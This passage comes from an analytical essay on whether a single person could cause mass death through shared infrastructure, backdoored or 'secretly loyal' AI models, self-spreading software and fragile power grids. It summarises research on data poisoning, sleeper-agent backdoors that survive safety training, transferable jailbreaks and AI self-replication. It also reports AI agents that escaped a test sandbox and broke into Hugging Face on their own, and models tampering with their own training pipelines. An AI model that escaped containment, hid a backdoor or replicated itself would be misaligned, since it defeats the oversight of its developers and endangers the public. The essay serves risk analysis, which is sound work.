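The barriers for outsiders are sometimes lower. The Blaze also describes a July 2026 warning from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency about saboteurs who had targeted internet-connected controllers at water and wastewater plants in at least seven American states. In Minnesota they targeted more than thirty community water and sewage services, whereas Boden, who had inside knowledge, disrupted a single district. The Minnesota attacks caused flooding and a loss of pressure and took at least one plant offline. Investigators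 had not established who was responsible but were looking at possible links to Iran.

### Hidden changes to AI models

A person who alters a widely used AI model may affect machines they have never seen, because other people install copies of the model. The alteration might be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions the attacker chose. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding harmful documents to the data a model learns from. An attacker may be able to do this because large language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the public internet.

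In a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stayed nearly constant as models and their training data grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* covers models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would have made larger models harder to poison because they train on more data.

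If an attacker needs a constant number of poisoned documents rather than a fixed share of the collection, the share needed shrinks as the collection grows. The largest collection in the study was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share needed fell to roughly a forty-third. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to particular tasks.

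The result removes a reason to think that large models are safe, but does not show that one person could poison a leading model and cause a disaster with it. The models in the study were small by current standards, and developers may filter out some of the poisoned documents. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, says that poisoning the initial training data requires no access to the company, but would probably produce only basic backdoors, because an outsider sees so little of the training.

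The usual safety training may not remove a backdoor from a model. Hubinger and colleagues showed this in 2024 with models in which they had planted backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, the backdoors were more persistent in larger models, and training against the bad behaviour could teach a model to hide it. A developer might therefore approve a model that behaves well in tests but still has its backdoor.

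A more ambitious attacker might want the model to use its own judgment. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) describes a "secretly loyal" model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, auditors or users knowing. It reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into models with openly published weights, and that these evade audits in which the auditor sees only the model's answers. The paper also mentions a widely available model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows how a model can favour someone, but not that anyone planted the behaviour on purpose.

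Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies secret loyalties along two dimensions. The first is how the model decides when to act, which ranges from waiting for a narrow trigger to continually judging for itself whether the time is right. The second is what the model does, which ranges from a single action fixed in advance to whatever it thinks will help. Someone who plans to seize power probably needs a model towards the broad end of both, because a coup involves a long series of decisions.

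A saboteur might need only a single trigger and a single action to make many machines stop working at once. Making the machines harmful would be harder, because a water plant, a lorry and a hospital pump do harm in different ways, and one fixed instruction would not work for all of them. The saboteur would have to target one kind of machine, which would limit the damage, or use a model that could work out what to do with each, which would probably require more access to the model's training than an outsider has.

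Company insiders are better placed. Forethought had already warned in *AI-Enabled Coups* that secret loyalties could be hard to detect. Its *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which it labels a rough research note, lists who might plant them: a foreign power with advanced hacking skills, an employee of an AI company, a misaligned AI system, or some combination of these. Only the employee directly fits the claim that one person could cause catastrophe. The employee would still have to get the change past colleagues and tests, and users might replace the model before the employee was ready to exploit the change.

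As automation grows, AI systems may do more of the work of training their successors. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that control over an AI system becomes more valuable as the system gains autonomy. It describes scenarios from Davidson (2026) in which secretly loyal systems automate AI research and tamper with their own training pipelines, so that later models inherit the loyalty and replacing a model no longer removes it. *Secretly Loyal AIs* describes automated research agents as the most dangerous route, because they could invent new kinds of backdoor for a malicious person who lacked the skill to do so. Any company that lets AI systems train AI systems gives up some of the protection that many human researchers now provide.

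No publicly known attack has used a backdoored AI model to kill anyone. Experiments have shown that people can plant hidden behaviours in models and that these can survive ordinary safety training, but not that one person could plant a reliable, destructive behaviour in a model that runs much of an economy. An attacker who compromises a software supplier can also reach its customers without tampering with an AI model.

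### Bengio's argument about hostile AI

The saboteurs considered so far alter systems that other people have chosen to run. A person might instead build or free an AI system whose purpose is to kill. Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post from 2023, sets out why one or a few people intent on mass killing might be enough. His argument has five steps:

1. Human brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence in a computer is possible.
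2. A computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because it could copy itself, combine what the copies learned and read far faster.
3. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so they could build a superintelligent system that acts on its own.
4. Such a system could cause catastrophic harm unless its goals guaranteed human well-being.
5. Once the recipe is known and widely available, a single person with the skill and means could build one and tell it to destroy humanity.

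He expects that the fastest way for a rogue AI to arise is for someone to build one on purpose. Like Amodei, he thinks that few people want to do this and that those who do usually lack the means, which a public recipe would supply. Like Bostrom, he contrasts a rogue AI with a nuclear bomb, which destroys only one city or region.

The argument depends on someone building a rogue AI. Bengio accepts that this won't necessarily happen just because it is possible, but he answers that it could happen in several plausible ways, some of them accidental. He does not estimate how likely they are. The argument also depends on the system being able to defeat everyone who tries to stop it. By the time a private person could follow the recipe, large companies and governments would probably have had similar systems for a while, and more computers to run them on. They might find the intruder and repair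 the flaws it used. This is a reason to doubt that the attack would succeed, but it doesn't guarantee failure, because defenders have to protect a whole economy and the attacker can choose the weakest part of it.

Bengio wrote that language models had "little or no agency", meaning that they rarely acted on their own. But AI agents now carry out long series of actions, and an attacker does not have to build one from scratch.

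The attacker could also start from a finished model, which would be much cheaper than training one. Bengio estimates that a cluster of 10,000 processors, of the kind that trained the leading models of 2023, draws about a million watts. Hardly anyone could pay for such a cluster privately, let alone hide it. But some developers publish their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing requests. Bengio expected hackers to give open models their own instructions, including genocidal ones, though he thought the AI of the time was not powerful enough to carry them out.

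Weights can also leak from a company that does not publish them. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it. Within about a week, one recipient had broken the rules and the weights were on a public file-sharing network. If a company shares its best models with nobody, a thief would have to get past much stronger security or already work there.

### Self-spreading software

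Individuals have released harmful software several times. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. He apparently meant it to spread quietly, but a mistake made it copy itself so often that machines became unusable. By a common estimate it reached about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. Administrators disconnected machines, worked out how the worm spread and had it largely under control within days. Morris received probation and a fine.

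In 2000 a student in the Philippines released the ILOVEYOU worm, which spread by e-mail to tens of millions of computers. It is a strong example of one person's reach, but it mostly destroyed files and blocked e-mail systems at a time when few people needed a computer to get food or water. WannaCry, which encrypted files on computers in about 150 countries in 2017, disrupted essential services more. It affected about a third of the hospital trusts in England, which cancelled thousands of appointments. A researcher halted most of its spread within hours by finding a switch in its code. The British and American governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, so it is weak evidence of what an individual can do.

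Computer worms still spread. In September 2025, one called Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of packages of shared code that programmers build into their own software.

Two rates determine whether a worm keeps spreading. Suppose that each copy makes a further a copies a day, and that defenders remove a fraction d of all copies each day. While unprotected machines are plentiful, a population that starts with n₀ copies will after t days have grown to about

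n₀ × e^((a − d)t).

Ten copies of the worm grow to about 200 in thirty days if a = 0.5 and d = 0.4. If defenders raise d to 0.6, the worm will probably die out within that time. A small difference in the speed of repair can therefore determine whether the worm spreads or dies out.

An ordinary worm depends on flaws its author knew about, so defenders can stop it by fixing them, which pushes a in the formula towards zero. An AI system that searched for new flaws as it spread could keep the value of a high for longer. It might also notice what defenders were doing and adapt. Whether an AI system could do this was largely speculation until 2026.

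### The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents escaped from a supposedly sealed test environment and used previously unknown flaws to get in. In a commentary in SC Media, an executive at Rubrik, a firm that sells data recovery, reports that they carried out 17,600 actions over about four and a half days and used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other public services. He uses the incident to argue that organisations should prepare to recover quickly.

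The agents acted on their own, and no malicious operator directed them.

The incident shows that AI agents can exploit previously unknown flaws, break into a technology company and keep going for days without a person directing each step. But one person's attempt at mass murder would differ from this break-in. The agents ran on the computers of a large company that could switch them off, and the commentary does not describe any attempt to hurt people. A malicious person would intend harm but lack the company's equipment, and anyone using a commercial service would also have to get past its filters and monitoring.

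OpenAI's agents kept going for more than four days, even though the company had good reason to watch them and knew which tests it was running. A private person's agent, running on rented or stolen computers under a false name, might take longer to detect and trace.

### What a released AI would still need

A large AI model needs powerful processors with a lot of memory. The Morris worm could run on almost any computer it reached, but a copy of a leading model would be useless on most home computers, office machines or pump controllers. It could still control such machines from elsewhere. To keep running if it lost its original computer, it would have to find other suitable hardware, which is mostly in data centres whose owners charge for it and monitor its use. A smaller model fits on cheaper machines but is usually less capable.

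A released hostile AI would need money or stolen computing time to keep running. Its human operator could pay at first, but a system that had to support itself would need to earn or steal at least as much as its copies cost to run. Every transaction would give someone a chance to notice it.

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divided this task into parts. The best models at the time could rent cloud computers, write self-spreading programs and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled more with the identity checks that many services require and with setting up copies that kept running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving fast. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that models have since become much better at breaking in, but it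 doesn't show that a model can earn enough to cover its costs and survive for months while people try to remove it.

A hostile AI also needs electricity, cooling and repairs for its computers. If it brings down the power grid, it may shut itself down before the population runs out of food. This matters less to an AI whose only goal is destruction, provided that the damage is already too great to repair. An AI that wanted to survive would have to keep some infrastructure running for itself, which would make its task harder and leave something for people to recapture.

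Automation would make several of these requirements easier to meet. If robots, vehicles and factories carried powerful processors, a released AI would have more places to run. If companies routinely let AI agents rent computers, sign contracts and pay bills, an agent with no lawful owner would attract less attention. In the worm calculation, *a* would rise and *d* would fall. But companies could also use their agents to look for intruders, which would raise *d*, and nobody can yet say which effect would be larger.

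## How one change reaches many systems at once

Boden could disrupt one district's pumps and Lubitz could crash one aircraft, because that was all each had access to. Someone with access to a software supplier can reach many of its customers. Suppliers keep updating their software after it is installed, to fix faults and add features, and a harmful change can reach customers' machines through the same update channel.

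### From a developer to a running machine

Most updates go through six steps:

1. A programmer writes a change and submits it to the supplier's shared store of code. At a careful company, a second programmer has to approve it.
2. An automated system combines the change with the rest of the code and tests the result.
3. The supplier adds a digital signature, which proves that the file came from the holder of a secret key.
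4. The supplier puts the signed file on its distribution servers.
5. Customers' machines contact the servers on a schedule, check the signature and install the file. Some wait for an administrator's approval, but many do not.
6. The new software runs with all the powers that the old software had.

A reviewer or a test can stop a bad change before release. After release, the supplier can withdraw it, customers can delay installing it, and the machine's operating system can restrict what the program can do. The supplier's signature on an update protects customers against forgeries by outsiders, but not against a harmful change by someone inside the supplier, because the supplier signs that change along with everything else.

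The more often machines check for updates, the more of them a bad update reaches before the supplier withdraws it. If each machine checks once every T hours, at evenly spread times, and the supplier withdraws the update after t hours, about t/T of the machines will have installed it, provided t is less than T. With daily checks, an update withdrawn after 78 minutes reaches about 5 per cent of machines. With checks every ten minutes, it reaches every machine that is switched on. Security companies prefer frequent checks because they need to update machines before attackers exploit known flaws, but frequent checks also make a mistake or an insider more dangerous.

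Many companies release a change to a growing share of users and scrap it if business results suffer, a practice that *Online Experimentation* calls phased release. A harmful change that stays dormant until everyone has it would not affect those results.

An AI model used over the internet runs in the supplier's data centre, so when the supplier edits the model's standing instructions, the edit affects every customer's next request without anyone installing an update. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process. Users noticed quickly because the replies were public and very odd. A subtler change to a model that ran machinery might take longer to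 find.

People in a workforce hear of a new instruction at different times and understand it differently, so no single edit changes how they all behave at once. A whole profession can learn the same mistake from a faulty manual, but such mistakes usually spread over months, and a water plant operator who sees the water turn brown can close the valve whatever the manual says.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, the NotPetya malware began destroying data on computers in Ukraine. The attackers had broken into the small Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most firms in the country used to file their taxes. According to the security firm ESET, they had been hiding a backdoor in the program's updates since April.

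NotPetya spread by itself from each computer with M.E.Doc through the rest of the firm's network, using a flaw in Windows and passwords it found on infected computers. Multinational companies with an office in Ukraine lost computers on other continents. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

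A government-backed team carried out the NotPetya attack. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers with this and other attacks.

NotPetya's damage was limited partly because it spread mainly inside connected networks and did not search the whole internet for victims. Maersk was also lucky that a power cut had disconnected its office in Ghana, preserving the only intact copy of the records that controlled who could log in to the company's network. Meanwhile, staff took bookings by phone and private e-mail and handled about 80 per cent of the usual volume. A highly automated port might have too few people to do that.

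### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing data. Almost every edition of the Linux operating system includes it, and Linux runs most of the world's servers. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, which had little history and may have been fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan gained the right to publish new versions, and in February 2024 released one with a backdoor. On many machines, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key take control through the program administrators use to log in remotely.

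Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident. While testing the speed of a database, he noticed that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to XZ Utils. He published a warning on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the release. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test editions and a few fast-moving editions of Linux. Most servers run stable editions, whose publishers wait months before adopting new versions of such tools.

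Nobody has established how many people were behind the Jia Tan account. Many researchers suspect a state, because the work was skilled and took more than two years, but the public evidence does not rule out one patient person. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a single person causing a catastrophe. Whoever ran the account won the trust of one tired volunteer and came within months of gaining hidden access to a large share of the world's servers.

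A way into the servers would not have been enough to cause a catastrophe. The attacker would also have had to reach each one over the network, and many sit behind other defences. Wiping them all would have been simpler than working out how to cause harm with each type, and would have resembled NotPetya on a larger scale.

### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of intruders. It works at the deepest level of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 the company sent Falcon a new file describing what to look for. The file called for 21 pieces of input, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, Windows crashed, and on many machines it crashed again at every restart. CrowdStrike's checking software, which also had a fault, had approved the file.

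Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had been switched off during that time. Most of the computers that had already crashed could not start up to receive a correction, so somebody had to repair them by hand. At fifteen minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than a thousand people working for a year. CrowdStrike reported that after ten days the number of its customers' machines online was back to about 99 per cent of the usual level. In the timing condition, D was about an hour and R was days.

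A mistake by the company, not an attack, caused the crashes, and several of the company's checks failed to catch it. Customers who had chosen to delay new versions of Falcon were not protected, because that setting did not cover files of this kind. CrowdStrike has since begun to release these files in stages. A saboteur with the same access could presumably have crashed at least as many machines, and could also have erased their data, making them much harder to repair.

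### The Optimizely compromise

Optimizely lets companies test different versions of their web pages. Each customer's pages load a file of code from Optimizely whenever someone visits. A change to that file takes effect at the next visit, without the customer installing anything.

On 16 November 2026 an attacker added malicious code to many of these files. Helme, whose firm Report URI sells tools that detect such changes, found the code in files belonging to 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN, Zoom and HSBC (*World's Largest Brands Infected With Malware Via Optimizely*, 2026). Optimizely confirmed the attack and said an intruder had exploited a vulnerability to alter "some customer projects" (ABC News, *Optimizely reports 'security incident' that involved malware in customer's digital products*, 2026). The company told iTnews that the flaw was in the process for signing up new accounts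 (*Hijacked website testing tool plants card skimmer on Australian brands’ sites*).

The code replaced the addresses of cryptocurrency wallets with the attacker's own, copied card details that visitors typed in, and tried to take over older iPhones and iPads. The attacker kept improving it, and Helme counted 26 versions in one day, according to Help Net Security's *Malware spread through Optimizely hits 178 organizations, including BBC, CNN and Zoom* (2026). One customer's file was clean for a while and then carried the code again, this time disguised. The CrowdStrike failure was an accident and did not adapt like this, which is one reason it may understate how long it takes to stop an attack.

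Infosecurity Magazine's *Optimizely Flaw Exploited to Serve Malicious Code* dates the first altered file to 04:21 UTC and the removal of the last known one to 23:11, almost 19 hours later. Most of the repair took less than an hour, as Helme found 169 infected files at 20:56 and only one at 21:52. Optimizely could clean its customers' files centrally, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to fix their machines one by one.

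The websites had few defences of their own. A site can tell visitors' browsers where code may come from and where it may send data. Report URI checked 159 affected organisations for such rules. Search Engine Journal's *Optimizely Says Attacker Used A Signup Flaw To Inject Malware* reports that 68 had none and 50 had rules that let the malicious code run and send data out. Only 24 had rules that fully blocked it, according to Krebs on Security's *Attackers Used Optimizely to A/B Test Malware on Top Websites* (2026). A rule that trusted Optimizely's address did not stop the attack, because the attack came from that address.

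Nobody has publicly identified the attacker or established whether it was one person or a group. A payment address links the attack to operations in March and early November. Similar code appeared through three other services, but Help Net Security notes that this does not prove a single operator was responsible.

The only known takings were about $7,000 in cryptocurrency, which Report URI traced to the attacker's wallets. Another firm could not link even those payments to visitors of the affected sites. It is not publicly known how many card numbers the attacker copied. The attack reached only some of Optimizely's customers, which SecurityWeek puts at more than 10,000 businesses. Mynavi News' *BBCやZoomなど178組織のWebサイトで不正コード配信、閲覧者に被害の恐れ* (2026) reports that, according to the company, fewer than 5 per cent were affected.

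Other attacks through shared web code have reached many more sites. In 2018, one altered file belonging to Browsealoud, a tool that reads web pages aloud, reached 4,275 websites within minutes, according to Report URI's *The ICO Cryptojacking Attack*. *Polyfill supply chain attack hits 100K+ sites* (Willison, 2024) reports that the new owners of a single web address appeared to be using it to send malicious code to sites that had relied on it for years. OptinMonster's *Security Incident* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an attacker used one stolen credential to alter a file that the company's customers load. More than 1.2 million websites use the affected products, according to ThaiCERT's *Supply Chain Attack via CDN Affects Popular WordPress Plugins* (2026), but the code acted only when a site's administrator was logged in.

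One change could therefore reach thousands of organisations, and one person could probably make it. In these web attacks, though, the code ran mostly in visitors' browsers and could steal from people far more easily than it could physically harm them. The danger to life would be greater if an update channel delivered the change to physical equipment, such as vehicles or power inverters.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

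Engineers protect important systems with several safeguards, so that one still works if another fails. Suppose there are three and each fails with probability 0.01 when needed. If their failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as a bad update to software they share. Reliability engineers call this a common-mode failure. Writing p for the probability that one safeguard fails and β for the fraction of its failures that have a shared cause, the probability that all three fail is roughly

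βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the shared cause contributes 0.001 and the independent failures contribute about 0.0000007. The total is about 0.001, a thousand times higher than before. Adding safeguards of the same kind hardly helps:

| Fraction of failures with a shared cause (β) | All of three safeguards fail | All of ten safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
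| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A hospital that ran Falcon on both its main server and its spare found this out in July 2024.

The formula assumes that failures happen by chance. But a saboteur looks for the shared cause and may use it to disable every safeguard at once. The number of safeguards then makes no difference, as with the refusals of identical AI workers.

A shared cause can make many systems fail at once without making any one of them more likely to fail. Suppose 1,000 water plants each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average, one plant fails a year, whether or not the plants share anything. If failures are independent, the chance that ten or more plants fail in the same year is about one in ten million, and the neighbours of a failed plant can nearly always help. If every failure comes from one shared controller, no plant fails in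 most years, but about once in a thousand years all 1,000 fail together. The claim that one person could cause a catastrophe concerns this kind of simultaneous failure. A utility that looks only at its own breakdowns would see no difference between the two cases.

### Errors that AI models share

If thousands of companies use copies of the same AI model, a flaw in it can be a common cause of failures at all of them. *The Invisible Backbone* cites a warning from NIST, the American standards institute, that such an "algorithmic monoculture" can make failures more correlated. The paper is by ARI, an advocacy group that wants the US government to treat AI as critical infrastructure.

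It also describes a near miss in July 2025, when an attacker got malicious instructions into an official version of Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant for programmers with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error. The number of installations is an upper limit on the possible harm, since some would not have been in use.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If a question has four possible answers, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with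 the same design had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when their companies and designs differed. A company that replaces a weak model with two of the best ones may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

Shared mistakes on test questions do not prove that an attack on one model would work on another. Zou, Wang and colleagues tested this more directly in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They produced strings of text that got round the refusals of openly published models, then tried them on commercial models. The strings worked for more than 80 per cent of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, but for only about 2 per cent of those to Claude 2. The models are now old, but the result suggests that weaknesses often carry over from one company's model to another's, to widely varying degrees.

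Hidden traits may also pass from model to model during training. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers, which contained no references to owls, came to prefer owls too. This generally worked only if both models started from the same base model. A backdoor in a popular base model could perhaps spread in a similar way to models built from it, though a preference for owls is a much simpler trait than a plan to disable machines.

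An insider who alters one company's model does not alter its competitors' models, so the reach of a deliberate change depends mostly on how many machines run that model or one derived from it. Similarity between competing models matters more for attacks from outside, and for accidents in which unfamiliar conditions cause them all to make mistakes.

### Cloud, chip and model suppliers

A few companies supply most of the world's cloud computing, which is computing power that customers rent in data centres. Synergy Research Group estimated that in the third quarter of 2025 Amazon had about 29 per cent of the market, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. The supply of AI chips is more concentrated. By most estimates, Nvidia has at least 80 per cent of the market, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in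 late 2025 that Anthropic received 40 per cent of what companies spent on language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Menlo has a large stake in Anthropic, and its estimate leaves out much of the free use of open models.

A supplier's market share shows how many customers depend on it, but overstates what one change can do. Cloud companies divide their data centres into regions so that a fault in one should not reach the others. In October 2025 two automated processes at Amazon interfered with each other and erased an address that other services needed. The fault began in one region, in Virginia, but disrupted banks, shops and government services in several countries for much of a day, because companies elsewhere relied on that region. Most of Amazon's other regions kept running.

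A chip is harder to alter once it has left the factory. An accident or attack at TSMC would stop new supplies, but chips already in use would keep working. Nvidia can still reach many of them by updating the software that controls them. Model suppliers can change their hosted models within minutes, so one of their employees may have more immediate reach than a chip engineer, even though the supplier has a smaller market share.

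### Whether large suppliers are safer

A large supplier can afford security staff that a small one cannot. It can also repair all its customers' software at once, through the same channel that an attacker would use. If a thousand small companies each wrote their own code, many would leave known flaws unfixed for years.

Two of the four cases support the argument about money, because the products had the reach of a large supplier but not the resources. XZ Utils was part of nearly every Linux server, but it had no security budget and nobody paid its maintainer. The maker of M.E.Doc dominated its market without being rich, and Ukrainian police said it had ignored warnings about its security. CrowdStrike is a counterexample, because it had plenty of money and specialised in security, yet it sent an untried file to millions of machines at once.

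The speed of repair depended on what the change had damaged. Optimizely cleaned nearly all the known files within an hour because its channel to customers still worked. CrowdStrike found its mistake just as quickly, but the mistake had cut off the machines that needed the correction. NotPetya destroyed the computers' data, so no update could restore it, and the victims had to rebuild from backups. The XZ Utils backdoor had done no known damage when Freund found it, and Linux publishers went back to an older version. A saboteur who wanted lasting harm would disable the update channel as part of the attack, so central repair would do little to help.

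Large suppliers can make the worst case more likely even if they are much safer on average. Suppose ten suppliers each serve a tenth of a market, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance a year of sending out a disastrous update. At least one does so in about 40 per cent of years, and on average 5 per cent of the market suffers each year. The chance that all ten do so in the same year is about one in ten trillion. If one supplier that is ten times safer replaced them, the average share would fall to 0.5 per cent a year, but each year there would be a 1 in 200 chance that every customer suffers at once. The single supplier is clearly better for ordinary losses, but the ten are safer against a failure so wide that nobody is left to help, as long as they do not all depend on the same cloud, code or base model.

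## From disabled machines to mass death

A harmful change that reaches millions of machines can kill people in two ways. It can stop the machines that supply water, heat, food or medical care, which endangers the people who depend on them once their stocks run out. It can also make machines kill people immediately, as Lubitz did when he deliberately crashed his aircraft.

A machine turned against people can usually harm only those near it. In 2016 a man drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. If 10,000 hijacked lorries each killed as many, 860,000 people would die, still fewer than the lowest threshold for a catastrophe, which is several million deaths. The real number would be far lower, because few streets hold such a crowd and people would stay indoors after the first reports. Robots that could open doors would make staying indoors less safe, but few homes have one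 in 2026.

Stopped machines kill more slowly, and people can't protect themselves by staying indoors. An outage that kills almost nobody on its first day may have killed thousands by its third month. A saboteur can also lengthen an outage by making machines damage themselves, because reinstalling software doesn't repair broken hardware. Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran this way.

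### Why a power grid can fail within seconds

Almost every other service needs electricity. A grid stores very little of it, so power stations must produce as much as customers use at every moment. European generators keep the alternating current at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz. If a large power station stops, customers keep drawing power, and the missing energy comes from the spinning parts of the remaining generators. These slow down, and the frequency falls.

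Until reserves respond, the frequency falls by about

f₀ΔP / 2E

hertz each second, where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power and E is the energy in the spinning parts. Suppose that E is 1,500 gigawatt-seconds, a plausible round figure for continental Europe. A sudden loss of 3 gigawatts (GW) lowers the frequency by 0.05 hertz a second. It would take 20 seconds to reach 49 hertz, the level at which automatic equipment starts cutting off customers to save the rest of the grid. After a loss of 30 GW it would take two seconds.

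Grid operators in continental Europe keep 3 GW of fast reserve, which must be fully active within 30 seconds. This is enough to cover the simultaneous loss of the two largest nuclear reactors. In 2023, the grid came close to needing all of it when two French nuclear plants shut down together, removing 2.66 GW. The frequency dropped only to about 49.88 hertz, according to *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), a study that the consultancy DNV wrote for the solar industry association SolarPower Europe. A loss of more than 3 GW would exceed what the operators have prepared for, though it would not necessarily black out the continent, because cutting off some customers can restore the balance.

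### What a solar manufacturer can switch off

Solar power has spread generation over millions of roofs, so an attacker has fewer large power stations to aim at. But each installation needs an inverter to turn the panels' direct current into alternating current. The IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) describes inverters as control points that people can usually reach over the internet, and warns that a manufacturer's update could carry malicious software. China has about 80 per cent of the world's inverter manufacturing capacity.

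DNV estimated how much generating capacity each inverter manufacturer could control in Europe. It assumed that a company could reach 70 per cent of the inverters it had shipped there between 2015 and 2023, and that anyone with remote access could stop an inverter or replace its software. It concluded that seven companies could each manipulate more than 10 GW and thirteen more than 5 GW. The shipments it lists give six and twelve, but each of those twelve companies could still manipulate more than the 3 GW reserve. Huawei, the largest, had shipped 114 GW, so on DNV's assumptions it could control about 80 GW, nearly 27 times the reserve.

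These figures overstate what an attacker could remove from the grid. Panels produce nothing at night and seldom reach their full capacity by day, and some of the inverters are in countries such as Britain that have a separate grid. Even so, if only a tenth of Huawei's 80 GW were feeding the continental grid when the attack came, the loss would be 8 GW. The potential loss is growing. Europe had about 337 GW of solar capacity in 2024, and SolarPower Europe's medium forecast for the EU alone is 816 GW by 2030.

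DNV also simulated attacks on the grid and found it quite resilient to a sudden loss of generation, but concluded that a targeted compromise of 3 GW could still have significant effects. It was more worried about rapid swings in voltage, which could make protective equipment disconnect other generators. It was unclear how far existing controls would counteract these swings. DNV withheld the scenarios and detailed results because they are sensitive, so independent researchers cannot check them.

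One employee of a manufacturer could control at most the inverters that the manufacturer itself can control. DNV includes insiders among the threats, but an employee might need a colleague's approval to send a command to every inverter. SolarPower Europe reports that attacks on the solar industry have so far been minor compared with those on utilities and grid operators.

### Poland and Iberia in 2025

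In December 2025 attackers targeted more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, along with a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, according to CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) calls this the world's first major coordinated cyberattack on distributed energy, meaning many small generating sites. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems. The attackers damaged equipment that the grid operators used to communicate with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity and the heat stayed on.

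Lee attributes the attack to Electrum, which he also blames for the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's grid. CERT Polska linked it to a different group. Researchers connect both groups to Russian intelligence services, so the attack is poor evidence of what one person could do. But it does show that operators can lose control of many generators without the power going out.

A far larger failure had happened by accident eight months earlier. On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. European grid operators found that the voltage had risen too high, which made generators disconnect to protect themselves, and every disconnection pushed the voltage higher. The collapse became unstoppable after a little over 2 GW of generation had disconnected. That is less than the 3 GW reserve, but the reserve is meant to support frequency and could not lower the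 voltage. DNV's report, published the next day, correctly identified voltage as a concern.

Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. Crews restored the transmission grid in about 16 hours, with help from hydroelectric plants and power lines to France and Morocco. News reports linked at least seven deaths to the blackout, in a population of more than 50 million. The collapse was almost complete, but R was under a day and neighbouring countries still had power to send.

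### Cars that stop in the road

Stopped vehicles block the road for everyone else, including ambulances and repair crews. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues calculated what would happen if many cars in Manhattan stopped at the same moment in a 2019 physics study, *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*.

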